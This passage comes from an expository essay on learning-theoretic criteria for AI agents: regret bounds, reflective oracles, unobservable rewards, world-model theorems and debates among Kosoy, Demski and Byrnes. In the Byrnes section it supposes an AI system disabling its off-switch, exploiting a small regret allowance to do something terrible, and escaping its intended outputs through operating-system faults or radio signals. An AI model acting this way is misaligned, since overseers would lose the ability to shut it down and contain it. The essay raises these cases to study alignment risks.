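In the comments on the post, Kosoy replied that the agent may touch the stove because it is exploring, which any agent must do to learn, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the story has already burned its hand many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't remove the guarantee that it will stop touching the stove.

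Kosoy conceded that the regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove, but thought that natural algorithms wouldn't do it. They follow a policy that is optimal for some plausible hypothesis, so they would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. She then considered a stronger requirement, that the agent converge on a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. This would exclude the perverse predictor, since with noise some of its guesses on odd bits would be right by chance, and the predictor would then needlessly lose points on the even bits.

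She soon found a problem with this requirement. Two incomplete models can both be true, one more specific than the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. An action that looks wasteful under the general model may bring good results under the specific one. She tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses never finishes learning that the stove always burns, because touching it might help in some way the agent hasn't tested.

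Her reply defends particular algorithms better than it defends the bound. Exploration explains why an agent would touch the stove occasionally, but the bound allows the agent to touch it at every step as long as it stays lucky. To serve as a test of a theory, a regret bound must itself exclude such behaviour.

A different remedy is to add hypotheses that limit bad luck, such as "the stove burns, and everything else causes an average loss of at most 0.3 per step". Good weather would then support a model with a lower limit, and touching the stove would count as a loss again. Matolcsi objects that such a hypothesis must specify the period for the average. A world with ever longer runs of good and bad steps will refute the rule that every ten steps include at least one good one, along with every similar rule. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on γ, and the definition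 of learnability no longer works. The agent might then have to consider that a stove turns things to gold after burning someone for half a lifetime, which it could test only by being burned for half its life.

### Agents that predict each other

Realizability is especially hard to achieve when the environment contains other agents. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others use. Such a prior contains a "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of strategies that allows this, because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the class and must also belong to the class.

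AIXI fails this requirement. Its hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI itself isn't, so they don't include an environment that contains another AIXI. Adding AIXI to the hypothesis class changes the Bayes-optimal policy, and the new policy may also be outside the expanded class.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Each question asks whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

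The random answers remove the paradox of an agent that does the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no would be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

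Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use such an oracle to construct a class that contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over the class. They show that posterior samplers in an unknown computable environment converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In 2025, Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and colleagues extended this work to a wider range of games, including known repeated games, where they proved the kind of convergence that Kalai and Lehrer had studied.

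The construction shows that agents can model one another without contradiction. It is less useful for agents that could run in practice, because a program can approximate the oracle ever more closely but not in any practical amount of time, and because the other agents' policies must also belong to the class. The convergence result is a form of eventual optimality, so it has the weaknesses discussed earlier.

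Incomplete models avoid the problem because they don't have to predict the other agent. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each hypothesis can specify the payoffs and leave the opponent's moves open. The best worst-case reward is then the value of the game, the most a player can guarantee against any opponent. An agent with low regret earns nearly this much against every opponent, including one that is cleverer than the agent and knows its algorithm.

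Kosoy cites a bound by O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband for an agent that has to learn the payoffs as it plays. If it has m moves, its opponent has n, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, its regret over N rounds is at most

4 · √(m · n · N · ln(2mnN²)) + 2

With two moves each and a million rounds, this is about 44,000, or 0.044 per round. A standard algorithm for adversarial levers has a bound of order √(mN), which doesn't depend on the opponent's number of moves. Kosoy's algorithm has logarithmic regret if the hypotheses have a suitable gap between them.

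Games with a changing state are equivalent to robust Markov decision processes, so the bound of order √T applies to them. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the value of the game rather than the best policy in hindsight because, in some of these games, any algorithm's regret by the hindsight measure is exponential in the length of an episode. An efficient algorithm with regret of order √T exists for agents that can see their opponent's moves, but there are no such moves to see if the opponent stands for everything the agent can't model.

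Outside zero-sum games, the worst case may be far too pessimistic. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that knows nothing about the other player can guarantee itself only 1 per round, by always defecting. It can do better with a partial hypothesis, such as that the other player cooperates with probability at least 0.9 whenever the agent cooperated in the previous round. Always cooperating then guarantees 2.7 per round in the long run. An agent with low regret under this hypothesis must earn about that much against every player who satisfies it, including tit-for-tat, even if it knows nothing else about how that player decides.

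Some agents respond to another agent's policy before that agent acts. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, which takes only the closed box. They also report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment whose uncertainty has no known probabilities. Their program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so these experiments don't test whether an infra-Bayesian agent can cope with a world much larger than itself.

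## Checking goals about things the agent does not observe

All the definitions so far assume that the agent receives its reward along with each observation. Many goals don't fit this assumption. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, but will probably never see the result. An imaginary AI system that wants as many paperclips in the universe as possible can't see most of them. An assistant that finds out how well it is doing by asking people can't ask at every step, because answering takes their time.

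*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the restriction to observed rewards as one of the main problems with AIXI, since humans arguably value things they don't observe. If Alice's utility depended only on what she sees, she would value an undetectable forged report of a cure as much as a real cure.

### Replacing the goal by its expected value

The usual workaround is to reward the agent for the expected value of its goal, given what it has observed. If u(x) is the utility of the state of the world x, and h is the agent's history, the substitute is

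u′(h) = E[u(x) | h]

For example, if Alice's observations make it 80 per cent likely that her donation saved someone, she gets 0.8 of the value of a saved life. Every policy has the same expected utility under u′ as under u, so the same policies are Bayes-optimal.

Kosoy has three objections to this in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. One is about the assumptions that efficient algorithms and regret bounds need. It may be natural to assume that the harm malaria does is the sum of the harm in each village. But u′ combines this sum with everything the agent believes about how its observations relate to the villages, so u′ may have no simple form. To show that it does, we would need a theory that refers to villages as well as observations.

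Another objection is that agents with different senses have different histories, and no natural prior covers all of those histories. Alice and a doctor in an African village both want fewer people to have malaria, but if their utilities are functions of their own observations, we can't say they want the same thing. This is a serious gap in a theory meant to help with AI alignment.

Her remaining objection matters most for regret bounds. The substitute u′ averages over worlds that the agent can't tell apart, but a frequentist guarantee must hold in each world separately. A guarantee about u′ therefore may not imply one about u.

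### The unseen patient

Suppose that in each of 1,000 rounds, an agent chooses treatment A or B for a patient it will never meet. The same treatment works in every round, and the other never works. Nothing the agent observes reveals which one works. Each cure is worth 1.

If the agent starts with even odds, the substituted goal gives it 0.5 for either choice in every round. Every policy therefore scores 500 and has zero regret.

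If the agent chooses A in k rounds on average, its regret on the real goal is 1,000 − k in the world where A works and k in the world where B works. The two add up to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more. Bayesian regret is exactly 500 for every policy.

The substitution hides this loss because it changes the comparison agent. Kosoy explains that this agent still knows what it would observe in the true environment, but has to calculate its rewards as if it didn't know which environment is the true one. Under the substitution, chance in effect determines which treatment works.

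The example contains no traps, since giving one patient the wrong treatment doesn't affect what the agent can do for the next. Someone checking a theory of unobserved goals must therefore both rule out irreversible mistakes and check that the agent can find out enough about its goal to pursue it.

If the agent can also use one round for a test that reveals which treatment works, leaving that round's patient untreated, it can test first and then cure the other 999 patients in either world. Its regret is then 1, however many rounds there are.

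When the test is available, the substituted goal is nearly harmless. Its comparison agent can score only 999, because u′ gives 0.5 for either treatment until the history contains the test result, so the comparison agent has to run the test even though it already knows the result. Under u′, the agent that tests first has a regret of 0 instead of 1, and an agent that never tests has a regret of 499. The workaround is therefore misleading mainly when information is hard to get or unavailable.

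### The price of information

One test is no longer enough if different patients need different treatments. The theory of partial monitoring covers such problems, in which the agent sees some signal after each action but not necessarily the loss. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) assume that an adversary secretly fixes a sequence of outcomes in advance. The agent knows which loss and which signal each action brings under each outcome, and its regret is how much more it loses than the best fixed action in hindsight.

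The original example is a spam filter, but treating patients works equally well. The outcome is the treatment that would cure the current patient. The wrong treatment gives a loss of 1, the right one gives no loss, and the agent learns nothing from either. A test adds a loss of c and reveals the outcome. The lowest regret that an agent can guarantee over n rounds is of order n^(2/3) if c > ½, and of order √n, ignoring logarithms, if 0 < c ≤ ½. If c = 0, the agent can test every time and have no regret. If no test is available, regret grows in proportion to n.

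The threshold is ½ because learning is hardest when each treatment would cure about half the patients. Either treatment then has an expected loss of about ½ per round, so a test with c = ½ adds almost nothing to the agent's regret. If testing leaves the patient untreated, c is 1 and each test adds about ½ to the regret. The agent then faces the same trade-off as the Explore-First algorithm, so its regret is of order n^(2/3).

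Every problem with finitely many actions, outcomes and signals falls into one of four classes. The conditions for these classes refer to neighbouring actions, which are two actions that tie for best along a boundary between the outcome frequencies that favour one and those that favour the other.

| Class | Condition | Order of regret | Regret over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms |
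|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever the outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | The agent can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours by playing only those two and actions that are equally good when they tie | √n | 1,000 |
| Hard | Estimating some of these differences requires other, worse actions | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | No combination of actions allows an estimate of some difference | n | 1,000,000 |

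*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) named the classes and covered almost all problems with two outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification by including problems in which an action that is never uniquely best can still supply the crucial information. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) finds the same four rates in a broader family of problems, but leaves open how to classify problems with a continuous range of actions.

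Anyone applying Kosoy's test would want a classification like this for agents in general, because it would let them determine whether a regret bound is possible before designing an algorithm. However, this one covers only environments without a changing state, where treating one patient has no effect on the next. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes extending it to environments with states but does not carry out the extension.

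### Goals that an experiment can measure

Kosoy blames the failure in cases like the unseen patient on a goal that depends on a difference with no observable consequences. She compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing in the world, rather than about people in Africa, whose health somebody can measure.

Her solution is to let the reward depend only on what she calls the instrumental state, the complete list of probabilities for the agent's future observations under every possible course of action. If no experiment could distinguish two situations, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. So when there is no test, the reward cannot depend on whether the unseen patient recovers, because the agent's future observations are the same either way.

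An instrumental reward function must also be continuous and affine. Continuity means roughly that a small enough change in the probabilities changes the reward only slightly. To be affine, the function must respect lotteries. If a state is indistinguishable from a lottery that gives state s with probability 0.3 and state t with probability 0.7, its reward must be

0.3 · R(s) + 0.7 · R(t)

Kosoy proves that these conditions hold exactly when a suitable experiment exists. The experiment must be certain to end, and the agent must be able to score its result so that the average score equals the reward at the moment the experiment began. Suppose the goal is the number of healthy people in a village of 1,000. The agent can visit one person at random and record a score of 1,000 if that person is healthy and 0 otherwise. The average score equals the number of healthy people, though any single score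 may be far off.

The experiment can be harmful and even destroy what it measures. In Kosoy's illustration, levers outside a closed box control machinery that shapes scrap metal into paperclips. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal, but also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin the metal. The agent has to look occasionally to learn what the levers do, and keep the shutter closed most of the time.

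She also proves a regret bound, for a setting in which the agent sees the state of its environment but doesn't know what that state is worth. One example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but has to experiment to find out which metal is heavier. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, an environment without traps, and an experiment whose expected length never exceeds some number of steps t. As γ approaches 1, normalised Bayesian regret is then at most of order

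[(τ + t) · (D₁ + 1) · (D₂ + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ))]^(1/3)

where τ measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be, and D₁ and D₂ are two measures of the dimension of the class of possible reward functions.

The algorithm is posterior sampling, except that the agent runs the experiment between episodes. Over about T = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the bound corresponds to a total regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. This is also the rate for hard problems in partial monitoring, and the reason is similar, since the agent gives up reward to make its measurements.

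If τ + t is 20 and D₁, D₂ and the unspecified constant are all 1, the formula gives about 1.5 at γ = 0.99, which is more than the largest possible regret, and about 0.1 at γ = 0.999999. Both figures leave out a term for learning how the environment works, which is of order √(1 − γ), again ignoring logarithms. This term vanishes faster as γ approaches 1, but Kosoy warns that it may be significant in practice because it depends on the dimension of the class of environments, which could be very large. She left environments with hidden states for later work.

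Instrumental rewards also work badly when the agent can die. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. If a dead agent receives the same blank observation forever, all outcomes after its death are the same instrumental state, so the robot's reward from then on is the same whether the person lives or dies. Kosoy considers treating the dead agent as a ghost that keeps watching but can't act, and calls this a fragile construct. She thinks an agent with an adviser, as in delegative reinforcement learning, could plausibly have a regret bound here, but has not proved it.

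A more permissive version, the semi-instrumental reward function, may also depend on the agent's history. An agent can still measure such a reward if it remembers that history. But for any policy, one can construct a semi-instrumental reward function that makes the policy Bayes-optimal under every prior, for instance by rewarding the agent for following it. Being optimal for some semi-instrumental reward function is therefore not evidence of intelligence.

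### Goals stated in terms of a model of the world

A goal such as "fewer people have malaria" is hard to express as a function of probabilities of future observations. Kosoy suggested in 2019 starting with a goal stated in a particular model and looking for the simplest instrumental reward function that agrees with it, but she left this for future research.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she proposes hidden rewards, which let one state the goal more directly. An ontology lists the states that the goal refers to, such as which people are ill, and gives rules for how those states change and what the agent observes in them. The rules may leave some things unspecified, as an incomplete model does. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes the world in more detail and translates that description into the ontology's terms. The reward depends on the ontology's states, whether or not the agent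 can observe them.

One can now define regret, Bayes-optimality and learnability for the real goal rather than a substitute. But nothing guarantees that a class is learnable, because the unseen patient also fits this framework. Kosoy leaves open which hidden reward functions have a semi-instrumental equivalent. She would like to know because the answer would connect this simple way of stating goals with a setting where learnability results exist.

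Another difficulty is that an ontology can rule out some observations. Suppose that, in the agent's ontology, people who recover from malaria never catch it again and blood tests are always right. The agent then considers it impossible for someone to test positive after recovering. If someone does, none of the agent's hypotheses fits. Kosoy asks why the real world should agree with an ontology that is an arbitrary feature of what the agent values. She calls an ontology undogmatic if it is compatible with every environment the agent could observe.

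Letting any state produce any observation would be an easy way to satisfy this requirement, but the agent's observations might then reveal nothing about its goal. Kosoy wants an undogmatic ontology for which the agent can also learn to pursue its goal when there are no traps, and a goal that doesn't reduce to a reward for observations. She shows that this is possible by using the instrumental states themselves as the ontology. A later note in the same article reports a way to construct many more examples, including some with finitely many states. There is still no general account of which ontologies work.

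It is also unknown whether a feasible algorithm can come close to Bayes-optimality for hidden rewards when there are no traps but the class is unlearnable. Treating the unseen patient Bayes-optimally takes almost no computation, since the agent only has to choose the treatment that is more likely to work. If Bayes-optimality were also feasible to approximate for a wider range of hidden rewards, approximate Bayes-optimality could remain a useful standard for goals that no regret bound covers.

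Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism offers a different solution, an ontology that is the same for every agent. However, the theory requires a constraint on values that she calls bizarre, and in 2023 she had only speculative explanations for it.

### Utility without any feedback

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, told Kosoy that learning theory is in a dire situation if an agent gets no feedback about its utility, although we can still ask what the agent should rationally do. Kosoy disagreed, because instrumental reward functions already cover agents whose feedback is intermittent and takes effort to get. They leave out only goals that the agent could never find out whether it had achieved, and she wasn't sure that these were interesting to study. This seems too dismissive, because some of these goals are ordinary. People write wills and care what happens to their children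 after they die, and the bodyguard robot in her own example has a goal of this kind.

Demski answered that the remark was about classical theories of rational choice, which make no particular assumption about whether agents can observe their utility. Leonard Savage's theory, for example, derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences between possible acts. Demski thought there was a kind of rationality to study even when agents cannot observe their utility, although the situation was dire for reinforcement learning. The example of the unseen patient supports this, because an agent that thinks A is 60 per cent likely to work should clearly choose A, even though no agent has a sublinear regret bound in that case.

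Kosoy then suggested that the "subjective" learnability described earlier could cover this case too, because an AI system could learn the user's unobservable reward function along with the rest of her knowledge. Suppose the user is 90 per cent sure that treatment A works. The comparison agent, which knows only what she knows, expects to cure 900 patients, and a system that uses one round to ask her expects to cure 899.1. Its regret is 0.9, even if nobody ever finds out whether the patients recovered. This standard can be used to assess the system, but not the user's own choice of treatment. Of the two standards, only Bayes-optimality still applies to that choice.

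## What a guarantee says about the inside of an agent

A regret bound limits how much an agent loses, but it doesn't specify how the agent makes its choices. Very different programs can satisfy the same bound. On a slot machine with several levers, one program might only record how often each lever has paid, while another updates a thousand explicit hypotheses about the machine. Some researchers see this generality as the main advantage of regret bounds, while others think the bounds leave out what matters most for safety.

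### Starting from what an agent should achieve

In her 2019 exchange with Abram Demski, Kosoy said that Demski was thinking about what happens inside an algorithm, while she was thinking about which desiderata it satisfies. A desideratum here is a requirement stated without describing any mechanism. She trusts this approach more because we can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but we should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is, since something made us want to study them in the first place. She accepted that cognitive science and applied machine learning give some clues about mechanism, though far from a full picture.

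Kosoy's approach can still lead to conclusions about mechanism, even though a regret bound refers only to expected utility. The algorithms she uses to prove regret bounds rely on posterior sampling, which draws explicit hypotheses about the environment. She therefore doesn't have to assume at the outset that intelligent agents predict, because prediction helps to achieve the bound. A bound on utility alone might otherwise seem to favour model-free agents, which learn directly which actions lead to high utility without predicting what will happen. She did concede that Bayesian regret already refers to a prior, so her definitions contain some notion of a model from the start.

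### Reasoning before experience

Demski answered that he had been talking about desiderata too. He suggested that Kosoy more or less knows which notion of regret she wants and looks for algorithms that achieve it. He said he was less sure which notion is relevant, and was looking for one that captures something he is trying to understand. Kosoy replied that she does both, and that refining the criterion remains important. They therefore agree on stating requirements precisely, but not on what the requirements should cover.

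Demski wants guarantees to cover reasoning that comes before experience. An agent that understands the rules of chess, for example, should be able to improve by thinking, without having to play many games. An ordinary regret bound hardly reflects this ability. Over a million games, an agent that loses 100 while it learns has given up only 0.01 per cent of the total, so a sublinear bound barely distinguishes it from an agent that worked out a good strategy beforehand.

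Kosoy objected that an agent needs training even to learn the rules. Demski agreed, but he had in mind an agent with enough training to learn the rules, perhaps indirectly, but too little to learn to play well by trial and error.

His other main example was a single game between agents that can read each other's source code. Such a game resembles a repeated one, because each agent can work out how the other would respond. Kosoy would study this with a population of learning agents that meet in pairs for one game each, so that they learn from experience how to reason about code.

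She also described a version in which each player submits a program that receives the other program as input and must always have an answer ready. At every time step there is a probability ε that the game ends, and the current answers then count as the players' moves. This gives step t, counting from zero, a weight of

ε · (1 − ε)^t

which is the same as discounting with γ = 1 − ε. A program can imitate tit-for-tat by answering "cooperate" at first, simulating the other program, and then copying its answers. If copying takes one step, the earlier result for the discounted prisoner's dilemma carries over, so cooperating is the best reply when ε is below a third.

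The two disagreed more sharply about logic. Demski saw logic as analogous to prediction, since being good at either plausibly helps an agent get reward. Kosoy thought natural models show how prediction helps, but she wasn't convinced that any show the same for logic, and said she would be very interested to be proved wrong. Demski also valued logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, because it helped him understand how mathematicians make conjectures. He thought this worthwhile whether or not it improved any regret bound for agents that learn from reward.

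Kosoy did find a way to express part of his idea in her own terms. In what she calls Turing reinforcement learning, the agent has a computer and can choose which programs to run. Suppose a short but slow program correctly predicts where the reward will be. The agent can learn from a few observations that the program is right, but the answers come too late to use. A long, fast program gives the same answers, but because it is long, the agent would need many observations to learn directly that it is right. The agent can instead run both programs in its idle time and learn that they agree. It then needs only a few observations and can still act in time.

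The corresponding desideratum would have separate limits for the two kinds of learning. The number of observations would depend on the complexity of the physical hypothesis, and the amount of computation on the complexity of the mathematical one. Kosoy called the idea "rather half-baked" and had not worked out the details, but Demski thought it would capture some of what he wanted. The idea also supports Demski's doubt about which notion of regret is right, because a bound on observations alone would not cover the agent's use of its idle time.

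### Starting from likely algorithms

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, describes an alternative that he and many other safety researchers follow. They start with an algorithm that could plausibly lead to human-level AI, such as the learning algorithms of the brain or a deep neural network, and work out how it might fail and how to prevent that.

Byrnes thinks it matters little whether one starts from algorithms or from desiderata. Someone who proves that an algorithm has a good property can call that property a desideratum, and someone who starts from desiderata will have algorithms in mind when choosing them. He cares more about whether one can rule out unusual failures indirectly. For example, an AI system might stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its goal while it is off. Byrnes finds it suspiciously easy to argue that this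 won't happen because disabling the switch would lead to a bad score, which a regret bound excludes.

Kosoy replied by comparing the argument to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure covers every attack that the assumptions allow, so nobody has to list the attacks, though such proofs still take hard work. She added that she does think about the unusual failures, to check that she hasn't assumed a problem away in her models.

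Byrnes's stronger argument is about a hypothetical kind of AI system that loses track of its goal when it revises its concepts, unless a special feature prevents this. If losing track of the goal lowers the system's score, nobody can prove a good regret bound for all systems of this kind. A proof has to use the special feature, so somebody has to deal with the failure directly before proving the bound.

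This seems right, and the comparison with cryptography doesn't refute it. A security proof covers all attackers, but it depends on how a particular protocol works. Similarly, a regret bound covers every environment in a class, but the proof has to show that a particular algorithm achieves it. Kosoy's own bound for environments with traps, for example, depends on the agent's ability to delegate. The bound is still useful because it shows that delegating is sufficient under the stated assumptions, which fixing every failure anyone has thought of wouldn't show.

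Byrnes expects the hardest failures to arise while a system is building its hypotheses. He considers Kosoy's proposal for an assistant that, judged by the user's own beliefs, should never leave her worse off than if she worked alone. The assistant predicts what she might do in the next hour, draws perhaps five possibilities at random, and picks the one it expects to leave her most optimistic about success. If her own behaviour has at most a 1 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the assistant's choice has at most a 5 per cent chance. The assistant takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs this extra risk.

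Byrnes accepts that the scheme is safe if the predictions are accurate. But if the user is about to have an original idea, the assistant can predict where it will lead only by having the same idea and working through its consequences. Byrnes doubts that a program can do this by updating the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. He thinks it has to try out lines of thought, set itself sub-goals and learn which kinds of thinking pay off. A program that does this is already pursuing goals, and it might conclude that disabling its off-switch would help it understand the subject better.

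Kosoy agreed that an advanced system needs this kind of learning, but didn't think this invalidated her approach. She said Turing reinforcement learning was her attempt to formalise such learning. She also said she studies a particular class of desiderata, not a particular class of algorithms as he had suggested. In her view, any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has a Bayesian regret that vanishes as γ approaches 1, for some natural prior. She believes this includes deep reinforcement learning, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

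Byrnes also points out that alignment, as he uses the word, concerns what a system is trying to do rather than how well its outputs perform. Regret bounds rarely limit bad outcomes strictly enough to make a system's aims irrelevant, even to someone who cares only about outcomes. A bound of √T over a million steps allows 1,000 steps with no reward at all. If the utility function treats no step as worse than 0, a system with hostile aims could use one of those steps to do something terrible and still satisfy the bound.

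A guarantee of this kind also covers only a program's intended outputs. The program might affect the world in other ways, such as by exploiting a fault in the operating system or manipulating memory to send out radio signals. Kosoy has suggested that homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, could in principle prevent this, but the technique is extremely inefficient in practice.

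### From good results to a model of the world

Other researchers have tried to prove that an agent with good enough results must have a certain kind of knowledge. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. They use "world model" to mean approximate values for these probabilities.

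The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomising. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This is a regret bound that covers many goals in a single environment.

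In the proof, the agent has to make bets. Suppose a robot can press a switch that turns on a lamp with probability p. Its goal is either to move left first and then turn on the lamp at most r times in 20 presses, or to move right first and then turn it on more than r times in 20 presses. The robot's first move commits it to one of these bets, and after that it can't influence the result.

If p is 0.35, the chances of "at most 6" and "more than 6" are about 0.42 and 0.58. The chances of "at most 7" and "more than 7" are about 0.60 and 0.40. An optimal robot therefore moves right for every r up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. Someone who sees only its opening moves can estimate p by dividing the switching point, 7, by 20, which gives 0.35. A robot with δ = 0.3 could switch one step early, at r = 6, because 0.42 is more than 70 per cent of 0.58, but it couldn't switch late, so the estimate would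 be either 0.30 or 0.35.

In general, the error in the estimate of p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment. The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. They need to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is, and Richens and colleagues prove that no one can recover the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour.

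The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin for every bet gets at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing about p.

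The same paper shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise. Asking the robot whether it would rather bet on r successes in a row or on s failures in a row compares p^r with (1 − p)^s. With p = 0.35, an optimal robot prefers two failures (0.42) to one success (0.35), but prefers one success to three failures (0.27). These two choices show that p is between 0.318 and 0.382.

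### When the agent sees only part of the world

In most realistic environments, the agent can't observe the full state. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds, but the goals refer to the hidden states. The agent may therefore achieve a goal without knowing it. After its opening move, it can even act at random, because these goals have no deadline and it will eventually make the required number of tries. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world at all.

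Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, therefore asks about predictions of observations. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and an event, such as seeing a green light at the end. The agent bets on whether the event will occur, and the actions are then carried out. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8, given everything the agent has observed. The best bet wins with probability 0.8. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, so its regret as a share of the best possible result is

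0.6w / 0.8 = 0.75w

If this regret is 0.03, the agent makes the wrong bet only 4 per cent of the time. For an event with a probability of 0.51, the same regret would allow it to be wrong about three quarters of the time, because the two bets are almost equally good. Low regret requires the agent to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent judges events that are close to a coin toss. Nayebi requires only that the average regret over a set of tests be low, and allows the agent to randomise its choices.

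Bets of this kind don't reveal exact probabilities. An agent that thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 makes the same bet as one that thinks 0.9. To tell them apart, one can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then repeat the question for different lotteries. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

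2δ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.001, this corresponds to a typical error of at most about 0.07.

The same reasoning shows that the agent needs memory. Suppose a robot is in a corridor that looks the same whichever way it came. The door ahead opens with probability 0.8 if the robot came from the left and 0.2 if it came from the right. A robot that doesn't remember which way it came must bet the same way in both cases, and its regrets in the two cases average 0.375 whatever it does. If pairs like this make up a tenth of the tests, its average regret is at least 0.0375, so an agent with lower regret must remember some of the differences. A Bayesian agent's beliefs would provide this kind of memory, although the agent need not store it as probabilities.

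### What the theorems leave open

These theorems show that an agent's behaviour contains certain information, but not how the agent represents it. An enormous table listing the right bet for every goal would satisfy them as well as a program that simulates the environment. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses its world model to plan, or what it "knows" in any deeper sense. Nayebi proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests have equivalent memories, but only if neither remembers more than the tests require. Even then, the agents may encode the information differently.

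The information also depends on the tests. If no test depends on a fact, such as the colour of the lamp in the earlier lever example, the agent need not know it. Even an agent that predicts the exact probability of every result of every action cannot determine some facts. Suppose a machine secretly tosses a coin and shows the result whichever of two buttons the agent presses. A second machine does the same, but reverses the result if the agent presses the right-hand button. On both machines, each button shows heads half the time, so the agent's predictions can't distinguish them. Yet if the agent presses the left-hand button and sees heads, the right-hand button would have shown heads on the first machine and tails on the second.

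These theorems also don't apply directly to the regret bounds that Kosoy wants. Those bounds concern an agent that starts out ignorant and learns to pursue one utility function in any environment in a class. Such an agent may learn much less about its environment than one that can achieve many different goals. With the noisy levers, it has to find out which lever is better, but it can have low regret without learning whether that lever gives a reward with probability 0.6 or 0.9. To conclude that an agent has a detailed world model, we would need a bound that covers many goals as well as many environments.

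The theorems also do not show what an agent wants. Richens and colleagues compare their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of the environment. Their own method infers the model from the agent's behaviour and goal, so it requires the goal as an input. The theorem assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it receives, which Byrnes thinks researchers have to establish.

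## Comparing the candidate theories

Kosoy's checks suit agents that learn by acting, but some of the best-known theories of agency address other questions. Logical induction, for example, is a theory of belief and has no rule for choosing actions. A fair comparison therefore also has to judge each theory by the standard it was meant to meet.

### AIXI and the choice of programming language

AIXI's standard is the highest expected reward under a prior that favours simple environments. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this standard into a measure of intelligence, which scores a policy π by

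Υ(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

where V is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Genewein and colleagues infer from the existing approximations of AIXI that scores can in principle rise steadily with more computing power and data, so the ideal may still be useful as a yardstick.

The weights w(μ) depend on the programming language used to measure program length, but the choice of language hardly matters for prediction. If translation into another language makes every program at most 100 bits longer, the limit on the number of wrong guesses Solomonoff induction makes rises by at most about 140, however long the sequence is.

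AIXI's actions have no such protection, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove. They take any computable policy π and construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of all computable environments for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, it gets 0 forever. They then choose a language in which this environment has 1/ε times the weight of the usual mixture. The two make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so no observation changes their relative weights. Deviating is worth at most

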